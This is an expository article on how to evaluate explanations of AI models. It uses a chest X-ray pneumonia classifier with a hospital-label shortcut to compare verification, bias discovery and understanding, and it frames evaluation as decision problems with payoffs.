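# Judging AI explanations by their use: verifying decisions, finding biases and understanding models

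## What explanations of AI models are and what they are for

An explanation of an AI model is information, given to a person or another model, about why the model produced a particular output or how it works in general. The research field that produces explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because modern models are too large to read. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018). A printout of every parameter and operation would describe the classifier perfectly, but nobody could use it. Explanations therefore leave out nearly all of this detail, and what they should keep depends on what the reader has to do with them.

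### Kinds of explanation

Practitioners mostly use feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output of the model being explained (the target model). For an image, the scores form a heatmap over it, called a saliency map. Three methods of computing these scores appear often in the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It hides random subsets of the words in a text, or of the patches in an image, and records the target model's output each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting variants close to the original input more heavily. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

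*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. If a model predicts a flu risk of 10% on average and 70% for one patient, the shares of sneezing, headache and all other features must add up to 60 percentage points. In symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ is the average prediction and φᵢ is the share of feature i. Each share is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the M features could become known. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so in practice software estimates the shares.

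Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, which consists of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It measures how strongly the score for a class depends on each grid, adds up the grids with those weights and keeps only the positive values. The result is a map of the image for that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, in which the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat and the map for "boxer" highlights the dog.

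Other explanations consist of whole examples. A similar example is a training case close to the present one, shown with its correct label. A counterfactual example is an altered input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. For images, a generative model can draw the altered version. *RoentMod* (2025) adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray and leaves most of the rest unchanged.

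Concept explanations describe what a model responds to in terms people have words for, rather than in pixels. One common technique is to find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as stripes, and test how much the output depends on it. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), "wiring" was one of the top concepts behind a model's sorting of chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The concept was active on scans with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

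Sparse autoencoders find concepts without researchers choosing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the target model's internal activity from a few active "features" in a very large set. A researcher then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One might be named "legal contracts" and another "text in the corner of an image".

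Language models can also produce a self-explanation, an account in words of why they answered as they did. For example, a chatbot asked whether a contract clause is enforceable might reply that it is not, because the notice period is too short. This reason is easy to read, but it is also an output of the model, and the notice period may not have influenced the answer.

Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 31% were about concept explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% were about feature attributions. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% reported using feature attribution.

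### Three goals and one X-ray classifier

In the same survey, the most common purposes for explanations were "enhancing trust" and understanding patterns in data, at 58.8% each, followed by debugging at 52.9%. Trust is a poor target for an evaluation because it can rise when it should fall. Three other goals are easier to define, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Suppose a neural network is trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from a referral hospital, where a third of the patients had pneumonia, and an outpatient clinic, where one in a hundred did. Each site prints its own label in the corner of the scan. The network learns something about what pneumonia looks like in a lung, but it also learns that pneumonia is more likely when a scan has the referral hospital's label, and its output depends on both.

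- Verification: a radiologist has one scan and one diagnosis in front of her, and asks whether this diagnosis is right.
- Bias discovery: an auditor asks whether the network uses the label at all.
- Understanding: a hospital that is about to install the network asks what it will output for a new scan, say one with clear lungs and the referral hospital's label.

The example is close to a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network could identify a scan's hospital almost without error. It classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans correctly, partly from the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner to mark left and right. The team then built training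 sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They measured each resulting network's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate in training, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 at a third. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new scans from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 at the third. The token was the most visible cue, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital, so an auditor who finds the token may not have found the whole bias.

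Ribeiro and colleagues had already distinguished trust in a single prediction from trust in a model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that one explanation may not serve both kinds of trust, because detecting bias requires knowing general patterns, while justifying one decision requires knowing the reasons behind it. The X-ray network is an example of how much these goals can differ.

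A saliency map that is brightest on the hospital label shows an auditor the network's bias. The radiologist learns much less from it, because patients at the referral hospital often do have pneumonia and this one may well have it too. If she rejects every diagnosis whose map highlights the label, she will reject many correct ones, an error known as underreliance. A map that draws her eye to a faint shadow behind the heart can help her confirm the diagnosis without revealing that the network also uses the label. A colleague who knows exactly how much the label adds to the score could predict the network's output for any new scan and still have no idea whether the patient is ill.

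Verification also fails, less obviously, when the network is wrong about the lungs themselves. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH scans and ran them on held-out NIH scans and on scans from Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false. The team measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the chest, and the maps of wrong flags usually looked as anatomically plausible as those of correct ones. Adding this measure to an error detector that was calibrated at NIH and used the network's own confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. They explain that whatever triggers a confident false alarm usually lies inside the chest, where the signs of a real finding also lie. They tested only one summary of each map and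 no radiologists, so a trained reader might still get more out of the maps.

Finding a suspicious component also doesn't establish what the model will do. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a type of image network whose "attention heads" each select parts of the picture to use. One head focused on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention moved towards the lungs. But when they switched the head off in a network trained for diagnosis, the diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the scans where the head had focused on the text and 5.2% of the others. They conclude that other components carry the same information. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses never depended on the text. The painting-over test doesn't rule this out, because it measured attention and not diagnoses.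 In either case, knowing about the head does little to help predict the network's output.

### How researchers have usually judged explanations

Most evaluations have used a proxy measure, a score that stands in for performance on the task, instead of testing any of these goals directly.

The most common criterion for judging an explanation is faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the target model's output. A researcher can test a saliency map's faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the image and checking whether the output changes sharply, or by scrambling the network's learned weights and checking whether the map changes. These tests measure different things, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some and fail others.

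A faithful explanation can still be useless. One example is a counterfactual that gives the decision boundary exactly but requires the applicant to become younger, which is impossible. Chapagai and colleagues give a stronger example. In one of their two networks, the values of the full class map that underlies Grad-CAM add up to the number of cells in the map times the difference between the class score and a fixed offset. The map is therefore closely tied to the output, yet it did not separate correct flags from incorrect ones. Experiments with people have also found that faithfulness does not track usefulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness is not always necessary if a user only has to decide whether to rely on a given output.

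A second proxy is agreement with human annotations. In the "pointing game", which Selvaraju and colleagues used for Grad-CAM, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the region that annotators marked. On 520 findings from Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues counted hits for at most 57.5% of the Grad-CAM maps, against 88.8% for radiologists. One network's maps hit 96.4% of the time for an enlarged heart on NIH scans, but hits are easier there because the heart is in much the same place whether or not it is enlarged. A map can also agree with a radiologist by pointing at a lesion she has already found, without helping her decide what it is or what to do next. For the network that uses the hospital's label, an accurate map would sit partly on the label and so score lower than a method that coloured in the lungs on every scan.

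The third is to ask people how satisfying, clear or trustworthy they find the explanation. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that such ratings favour simple descriptions and so lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. A tidy heatmap over the lungs may please a radiologist most when the diagnosis is wrong. Studies that collect both ratings and performance have found that ratings can mislead.

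### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, and much of the later literature uses their terms. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. For example, radiologists diagnose patients using the classifier, with and without its explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add how much explanations written by people help others do the same task as a demanding baseline.

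A human-grounded test uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. This simplification suits some goals better than others. A lay participant can learn to predict the output of an X-ray network that relies heavily on a printed label, but cannot check a diagnosis of pneumonia. A study of verification with lay participants therefore needs material they can judge.

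A functionally-grounded test involves no people. It computes a proxy, such as a faithfulness score or the number of words in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but also acceptable for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical. They hold that, in general, the claim should match the test, so researchers who claim that their explanations help doctors should show this in tests with doctors.

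Few papers follow that rule. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported some kind of study with people.

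The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search terms did not include "user study" and would have missed a paper whose abstract used only that phrase to describe its evaluation. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to look for user studies in the papers themselves and found them in 11% of papers from machine-learning conferences, where 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness. The model's answers matched a manual check in 88% of 25 cases. The 128 studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students instead of the doctors or pilots the method was for. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought the explanation was explainable.

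## Choosing the goal and stating it as a decision with a score

Before recruiting anyone for a test, an evaluator has to decide who will use the explanation, what they will do with it, and what counts as doing it well. For the pneumonia network, the claim "With the heatmap, radiologists reject more of the network's false alarms and no more of its correct diagnoses" specifies all three, and a test could show it to be false. The claim that "radiologists find the heatmaps helpful" specifies only who the users are.

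### The case for starting from a use

*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) argues for judging explanations by how well they help people do a task. At the time, most studies of explanations aimed to raise or calibrate trust. Davis and colleagues trace this aim to the recommender systems of around 2000, whose builders understood them well and wanted explanations that would get customers to accept the recommendations. The builders of neural networks no longer knew why their systems worked, but researchers kept measuring trust. Davis and colleagues object that a designer can raise trust directly, for instance by obscuring what the system can do, whereas deserved trust grows slowly out of good experience. Researchers also can't score an explanation by comparing it with the correct one, because for most models nobody has a correct one. Researchers in data visualisation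 have the same problem with charts, so they measure how well people do a task with them. Davis and colleagues propose doing the same for explanations by randomly assigning people to get either the model's outputs alone or the outputs with explanations, then comparing the two groups' performance.

The task depends on the user. Davis and colleagues distinguish developers, end users and "imposed users", the people a model's decisions affect. For the X-ray network, these are the engineers, the radiologist and the patient.

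Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, extend the demand to research on the inner workings of neural networks. They call such work actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. They grade it on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. "Could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and a full specification with implementation details is at the top. Validation is the evidence that the action does any good. A paper that only reports an attention head focused on corner text would rank low on both. Adding a recommendation to switch the head off before installing the network at another hospital would make it concrete, but only a trial of the modified network would validate it. The trial is needed because switching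 off such a head made no special difference in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's test.

Orgad and colleagues also want explanations to beat simple alternatives. They say researchers often "grade on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. On AxBench, a benchmark they cite, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The X-ray auditor also has simple alternatives. She could compare the network's error rates at the two hospitals, or cover the corners of 200 scans and run the network again. If these checks expose the label in an afternoon, saliency maps are worth using only if they expose it faster or find something the checks miss.

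In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them by how closely they reconstructed a model's internal activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what error would be low enough or what a lower one would make possible. The team learned more from tasks with a checkable outcome. It had predicted, for example, that a classifier built on a few of these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not.

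The wider field has the same gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the papers they analysed proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In their survey, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

### The parts of a decision problem

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn the advice into a formal object, the decision problem. It has five parts:

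- the actions, A, that the user can choose between;
- the states, S, which are the possible facts of the matter, of which exactly one is true and the user does not know which;
- a utility function, u(a, s), which gives a score to each action in each state;
- a prior, p(s), the probability of each state before the user sees anything about the case;
- a signal, V, which is everything the user sees before choosing: the input x, the model's output ŷ and the explanation z.

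A joint distribution p(v, s) describes how often each signal occurs with each state. An ideal user who sees the signal v calculates the probability of each state, p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v), and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s). The ideal user's performance limits how much any explanation can add. Actual users fall short of this limit, so a study measures the explanation's utility as B − B₀, where B is the average score of people with the explanation and B₀ is the average score of people with the same inputs and outputs but no explanation. The difference is negative when people score worse with the explanation.

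Guo and colleagues say that any use fits this form if someone can define the true state and the user is uncertain about it when choosing. Their main example is a physician who uses a chest X-ray, a risk score and an explanation to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. No biopsy scores ε, a number between 0 and 1. The expected score of a biopsy is the probability of disease, so the physician should order one whenever that probability exceeds ε.

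The signal covers more than the explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), *explanation utility* depends on the task, the evidence and the user as well as on the explanation's text. A heatmap may help a radiologist who has only the scan and be worthless to one who also has last month's scan. An evaluator should therefore write down what else the user will see.

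Future users can help fill in the list of actions. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers to imagine using an AI system to set drug doses or place students in computer science courses. From the interviews they compiled 60 actions that relied on 12 categories of information. An observer could record many of these actions, such as calling the pharmacist. Others were changes of mind. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables the model had used, could only think of trusting it more. An evaluator can score a change in trust only if it leads to a choice or the doctor states a probability that the output is right.

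### Verification: is this diagnosis right?

The three goals from the X-ray example now become three decision problems. All the payoffs below are invented for illustration.

In the first case, the network has flagged a scan as pneumonia, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the diagnosis. The state is whether the patient has pneumonia. The prior is the share of the network's flags that are correct, and the signal consists of the scan, the flag and the heatmap.

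| Radiologist's action | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the diagnosis | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reject the diagnosis | 0 | 1 |

Here a missed pneumonia lowers the score by 1 point and unnecessary antibiotics lower it by 0.25. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected score is p + 0.75(1 − p) for accepting and 1 − p for rejecting, so the radiologist should accept whenever p is above 0.2.

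An explanation can improve accuracy but lower the average score under these payoffs, so reporting only accuracy can make a harmful explanation look helpful. Suppose that 60 of 100 flagged patients have pneumonia and that radiologists without heatmaps accept every flag. With heatmaps, they reject 30 of the 40 false alarms, but also 10 of the 60 correct diagnoses. Their accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but their average score falls from 0.90 to 0.875 because they lose 10 points for the ten missed pneumonias and gain only 7.5 for the thirty avoided courses of antibiotics.

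The hard part of this problem is determining the state, which is whether each patient had pneumonia, because the X-ray doesn't always show it. If a panel of radiologists labels the same scans, the labels will include mistakes that radiologists tend to share, and a heatmap that leads a participant to make one of these mistakes will raise the score. Laboratory tests or the later course of the illness are better evidence, but hospitals may have them only for patients whom a doctor already suspected of being ill.

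Guo and colleagues' biopsy example avoids part of the difficulty. Without a biopsy, nobody learns whether the patient has the disease, so skipping it gets the same score, ε, in either case. The evaluator can then score every decision, but missing a disease counts exactly as much as sparing a healthy patient the procedure.

### Bias discovery: does the network use the label?

The auditor's case is a whole network, and her action is a report. Suppose she considers two possible shortcuts, the hospital's printed label and the leads of heart monitors, and each network in the test uses at most one. The prior is the share of networks that use each shortcut. Her signal is a set of scans with the network's outputs and explanations.

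| Auditor's report | Network uses the label | Network uses the leads | Network uses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It uses the label" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "It uses the leads" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "It uses neither" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Naming the wrong shortcut earns partial credit because the hospital still holds the network back, even though the engineers then repair the wrong thing. Reporting a shortcut in a sound network wastes the engineers' time. Guo and colleagues score their auditing example more strictly, giving 1 for naming the bias in the training data and 0 for anything else.

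Each column of the table needs a definition that someone can check. For example, "uses the label" might mean that painting over the label shifts the predicted probability of pneumonia by at least ten percentage points on at least 5% of scans. Without such a rule, two evaluators could disagree about the same network. This could easily happen, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a scan revealed which hospital it came from. A network might identify the hospital from the texture of the image and ignore the label completely. An auditor who reported that the network identifies the hospital would be right about the danger, but the answer would be wrong under this table because the network doesn't use the label.

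Evaluators usually make sure of the state by planting the bias. For one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained two transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on online comments, one with the toxic comments and one without. The user then had to judge whether a model had seen toxic comments. Answers can be scored without dispute, but the question tells the user what to look for, which nobody does in a real audit. Davis and colleagues instead propose asking participants to describe in their own words how a flawed model decides, for example, that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. This is closer to an audit, but the evaluator must decide beforehand whether "it looks at the corner" counts as finding the label.

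The number of cases also matters. A radiologist can judge a hundred scans in a study, and each scan is a new case. If fifty auditors all examine the same biased network, the study has only one case, and their success doesn't show whether they would also have called an unbiased network biased. The table is only useful if the study includes several networks, some of them without the bias.

### Understanding: what will the network do?

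The hospital about to install the network wants to know how it behaves. Davis and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a person's mental model directly, so tests of understanding usually measure prediction instead. The participant studies some of the network's past outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its output on a new scan. The state is that output, and the prior is how often the network gives each answer.

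| Participant's prediction | Network outputs "pneumonia" | Network outputs "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 1 | 0 |
| "No pneumonia" | 0 | 1 |

The truth is cheap here, since the evaluator only has to run the network.

A high score may not show understanding. If the network outputs "no pneumonia" for 90% of the new scans, a participant who always gives that answer scores 0.9 without understanding the network. A doctor who ignores the network and reads the scans will also score well if the network is usually right. The evaluator can guard against both problems by choosing scans on which the cues conflict, such as clear lungs with the referral hospital's label, and by including equal numbers of each output. Davis and colleagues suggest other proxies for understanding. Participants could match an unlabelled output to one of several models they have studied, or study examples for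 as long as they like while the evaluator records how soon they can predict correctly.

Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no gives more information per scan. It requires a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. A common choice is 1 − (q − s)², where q is the reported probability and s is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who is 70% sure the event will happen has an expected score of 0.79 if they report 0.7, but only 0.70 if they report 1. Guo and colleagues show that every utility function has an equivalent proper scoring rule, so an evaluator can turn any of the three problems here into a question about beliefs.

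### Five purposes and one formula

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, start from a wider list of purposes. For each purpose p, they define the value of an explanation ξ as

M_p(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)].

For each purpose, X is what the explanation is meant to improve: the AI system, the person, or the two as a team. X⁺ is X after interaction with the explanation, and φ is a score such as accuracy. E is the average over a population of pairs, each with a person (H) and an AI system (AI). Two of the five purposes replace φ(X⁺) with a more specific quantity.

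| Purpose | What they average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | φ(AI⁺) | An engineer debugs and retrains a classifier |
| Knowledge extraction | φ(H⁺) | A medical student diagnoses patients after lessons from an AI |
| Reliance calibration | φ(HAI⁺), the score of the team | A safety driver anticipates a self-driving car's needless braking |
| Actionable recommendation | Follows × Benefit | A rejected applicant acts on advice about getting a loan |
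| System engagement | Engagement | Viewers take up a streaming service's suggestions |

Verification belongs under reliance calibration. Bias discovery is a step towards model improvement, but the two scores can differ because an auditor may find the label while the engineers fail to remove its influence. Understanding the model has no row of its own. Knowledge extraction looks similar, but it is scored on what the person has learned about the subject. The medical student has to diagnose patients correctly but doesn't have to be able to predict the AI.

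The formula for recommendations accounts for how many people follow the advice, which a purely mathematical measure would miss. Advice worth £500 to each applicant who follows it has a value of £400 per applicant if 80% follow it, while advice worth £1,000 has a value of £300 if 30% do.

Unlike Guo and colleagues' decision problem, the formula doesn't require a true state, so it can include engagement, where there is no fact for the viewer to get right. Without a true state, it also gives less protection against a badly chosen score. A streaming service could use it to select the explanations that keep people watching longest, whether or not they enjoy the films.

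Kenny and colleagues recommend comparing several explanations with a no-explanation control, and they consider the resulting ranking more important than the raw scores. This is reasonable for a researcher choosing between methods. A hospital also needs to know the size of the difference, because a heatmap that ranks first by half a percentage point may not be worth the radiologists' time.

### Objections to judging explanations by use

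David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, defends research with no application in view. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassworks of Murano, near Venice, in 1600. Craftsmen there had learned to grind glass into spectacles, which had enormous practical value. In 1609 Galileo used Murano lenses to raise the magnification of the new spyglass from three-fold to twenty-fold, and showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, and that researchers should pursue the question even if they can't think of a practical reason to.

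His opponents concede much of this. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work "imperative" and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods presented as useful to someone, and exempt research whose goal is scientific understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept projects that start from curiosity, but want researchers to check the resulting insight on a task with a measurable outcome, so that they notice if they are fooling themselves.

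The telescope fits that last position rather well. It had passed a practical test on ships before Galileo used it to study planets. Galileo also had a definite question. After a reader objected that the story made him look idly curious, Bau added that the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun had shaped what Galileo looked for. The analogy supports letting researchers choose their own questions, but it gives no reason to accept an untested claim that a heatmap helps radiologists.

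Another objection is that people may be owed reasons even if the reasons improve nothing. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model to identify weak teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh uses the case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue for a right based on "informed self-advocacy". By this she means the ability to represent one's interests to those who make the rules, plan one's conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) finds that reason-giving in law has three functions besides better decisions: due process, recognition of the people involved as human agents, and the authority of the decision-maker.

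Whether such a right exists is disputed. *No right to an explanation* argues that there isn't one for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. Some laws require explanations anyway. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and from January 2027 Colorado will require explanations of consequential automated decisions.

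A utility score can show whether an explanation serves the purpose behind a lender's duty to explain. It cannot settle what people are owed, and a lender whose explanations score low still has that duty. Much of self-advocacy consists of things people do, which can be tested. Davis and colleagues describe suitable tasks in which participants are given a decision and say whether it came from incorrect data, biased data or a bad inference, or what they would have to change to get a better outcome. Ankolekar, in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, likewise recommends asking whether patients can use an explanation rather than whether they received one. Measuring use leaves out the value of being treated as someone who deserves an answer, which is hard to express in a payoff table.

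A single score can obscure whose benefit it measures. In Kenny and colleagues' formula for recommendations, the benefit may be the applicant's loan or the bank's interest payments. In Mansi and colleagues' scenarios, doctors and teachers use the system, but its results affect patients and students. Writing down the payoffs at least shows whose benefit is being counted, and an evaluator can fill in a separate table for each party.

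The evaluator can also score over a whole class of decision problems instead of committing to one payoff table, as Guo and colleagues propose. They note, for example, that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. When the state is yes or no, the class reduces to a family of simple scoring rules, one for each threshold μ between 0 and 1, where μ is the probability at which the user should switch from one action to the other. If an ideal user scores at least as well with one signal as with another at every μ, the first signal is at least as good for every possible payoff table.

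In the heatmap study above, which recorded people's actual decisions, the heatmaps prevented 30 unnecessary treatments and caused 10 missed pneumonias. They help if a missed pneumonia is less than three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which corresponds to a threshold above 0.25, and do harm if it is more than three times as bad. A hospital manager and a patient may disagree about this ratio, but both can use the result.

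This calculation holds the radiologists' decisions fixed, but they might have accepted and rejected different scans if they had been told to weigh the errors differently. Asking them for probabilities solves this, because the evaluator can then apply any threshold. Changing the weights still cannot account for an outcome missing from the table, so if patients also care about how long they wait for a result, someone has to add waiting time to the score.

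## Working out in advance how much an explanation could help

Before running a trial, an evaluator who has written down the decision problem can use it to estimate how much an explanation could help. If even an ideal user could hardly beat a fixed rule such as "accept every diagnosis", no explanation can help much on that task, and the evaluator would learn little about the explanation from a trial with no measured effect. Guo and colleagues therefore define three quantities: how much anyone could gain, how much of that gain people are missing, and how much they gain in practice. All three are differences between average scores, so they depend heavily on the payoffs.

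### One warning under three sets of payoffs

Suppose that a network's diagnoses are right for 80% of scans, and that its explanation amounts to a warning, which appears on 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the right ones. For now, the user sees the warning but not the scan. In 100 cases she will meet the following:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
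| Warning | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| No warning | 72 | 8 | 90% |

Suppose she earns 1 point for accepting a right diagnosis or rejecting a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. Without warnings, she does best by accepting every diagnosis, which earns her an average of 0.80 points per case. With warnings, she rejects the 20 diagnoses that have one and accepts the other 80. She is correct on 12 of the 20 and 72 of the 80, so her average rises to 0.84.

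Now suppose that accepting a right diagnosis earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 4 and rejecting earns 0. Accepting everything yields 80 − 80 = 0 points, the same as rejecting everything. If she accepts only the 80 diagnoses without a warning, she gets 72 − 32 = 40 points, or 0.40 per case, so the same explanation is now worth ten times as much.

Part of the difference arises because the scores now span five points instead of one, but dividing by five still leaves a gain of 0.08, twice the original. The rest comes from the threshold at which she should switch from rejecting to accepting. Under the simple payoffs, she should accept any diagnosis that is more likely right than wrong. When an error loses her 4 points, she should accept only if the chance that the diagnosis is right exceeds 80%. Before she sees a warning, that chance is exactly 80%, so she is undecided, which is when information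 is most valuable. If a wrong acceptance lost her only 0.25 points, the threshold would be 20%. She should then accept even a diagnosis with a warning, so the warning would have no value because it wouldn't change her decision.

### The three values

Let R(V) be the average score of an ideal user who sees the signal V, and R(∅) the score of an ideal user who knows only the prior:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

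R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where X is the input, such as the scan. The formula omits the explanation, Z, because an ideal user who has the input gains nothing from an explanation of this kind (proved below). The theoretic value is therefore the same for every explanation method. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues divide it into two parts using R(Z), the score of an ideal user who sees only the explanation. The first part, R(Z) − R(∅), is the explanation's independent value. The second, R(X) − R(Z), is the value the user still has to get from the input. In the example with heavily penalized errors, the warning has an independent value of 0.40. If a perfect reading of the scan would settle every case, R(X) and the theoretic value are both 0.80.

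The human-complementary value measures how much an explanation could add to the decisions people already make without one. The evaluator collects the decisions, D, that people make with the input and the model's output but no explanation, and calculates R(X) − R(D), where R(D) is the score of an ideal user who sees only those decisions. Suppose radiologists reject 30% of the wrong diagnoses and 15% of the right ones. In 100 cases they accept 68 right and 14 wrong, which earns 68 − 56 = 12 points. An ideal user could do no better than copy them, so R(D) is 0.12 and the human-complementary value is 0.68. The warnings alone can supply some of that 0.68. If they are no more common on the errors that radiologists miss than on those they catch, an ideal user who sees both the decisions and the warnings scores 0.40, 0.28 more than with the decisions alone.

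The behavioural value, B − B₀, is people's average gain from the explanation in a randomized trial. If the radiologists score 0.22 with warnings, the behavioural value is 0.10, only about a third of the gain possible with the warnings.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman, who co-developed the framework, recommends working out the values in this order and running the trial only if the first two are high. The theoretic value can be worked out without participants, and the human-complementary value requires a pilot group but doesn't require building an explanation.

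Calling the theoretic value "high" requires something to compare it with. Guo and colleagues suggest R(∅), but the ratio of the two depends on where the scale's zero is set. In the example with heavy penalties for errors, R(∅) is zero and the ratio is undefined. An evaluator can more safely compare the value with something concrete, such as the penalty for one wrong acceptance.

The human-complementary value measures the information in people's decisions, not how good those decisions are. If radiologists chose the wrong action every time, an ideal user could reverse their choices and score perfectly, so the human-complementary value would be zero even though the radiologists had the most room to improve. Nobody can score higher than R(X), so the behavioural value can be at most R(X) − B₀.

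This matters under the simple payoffs, where the same radiologists score 0.74, less than the 0.80 they would get by accepting every diagnosis. Anything that persuades them to accept more diagnoses can raise their score, even if it contains no information about the scan. Guo and colleagues recognise that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value in this way, and treat it as a sign of poor task design, since telling participants the base rate could have improved their decisions.

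### Estimating the values from data

To calculate R(X), an evaluator needs a set of cases with known answers and an estimate of p(s | x), the probability of each state given the input. Counting how often each state occurred with each input does not work for images and text, because no two inputs are the same. Each scan occurs once, with one answer, so the estimate gives that answer a probability of 1, and an ideal user relying on it would score perfectly even if the answers had been assigned at random.

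Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. Group similar explanations. Then, among cases with the same explanation group and the same model output, group similar inputs.
3. In one half, count how often each state occurs in each input group, and find the best action for that group.
4. Score those actions on both halves. Discard the grouping if the score on the half used for counting is higher by more than a small tolerance, usually 0.01.
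5. Repeat with different numbers of groups and keep the grouping with the highest score.

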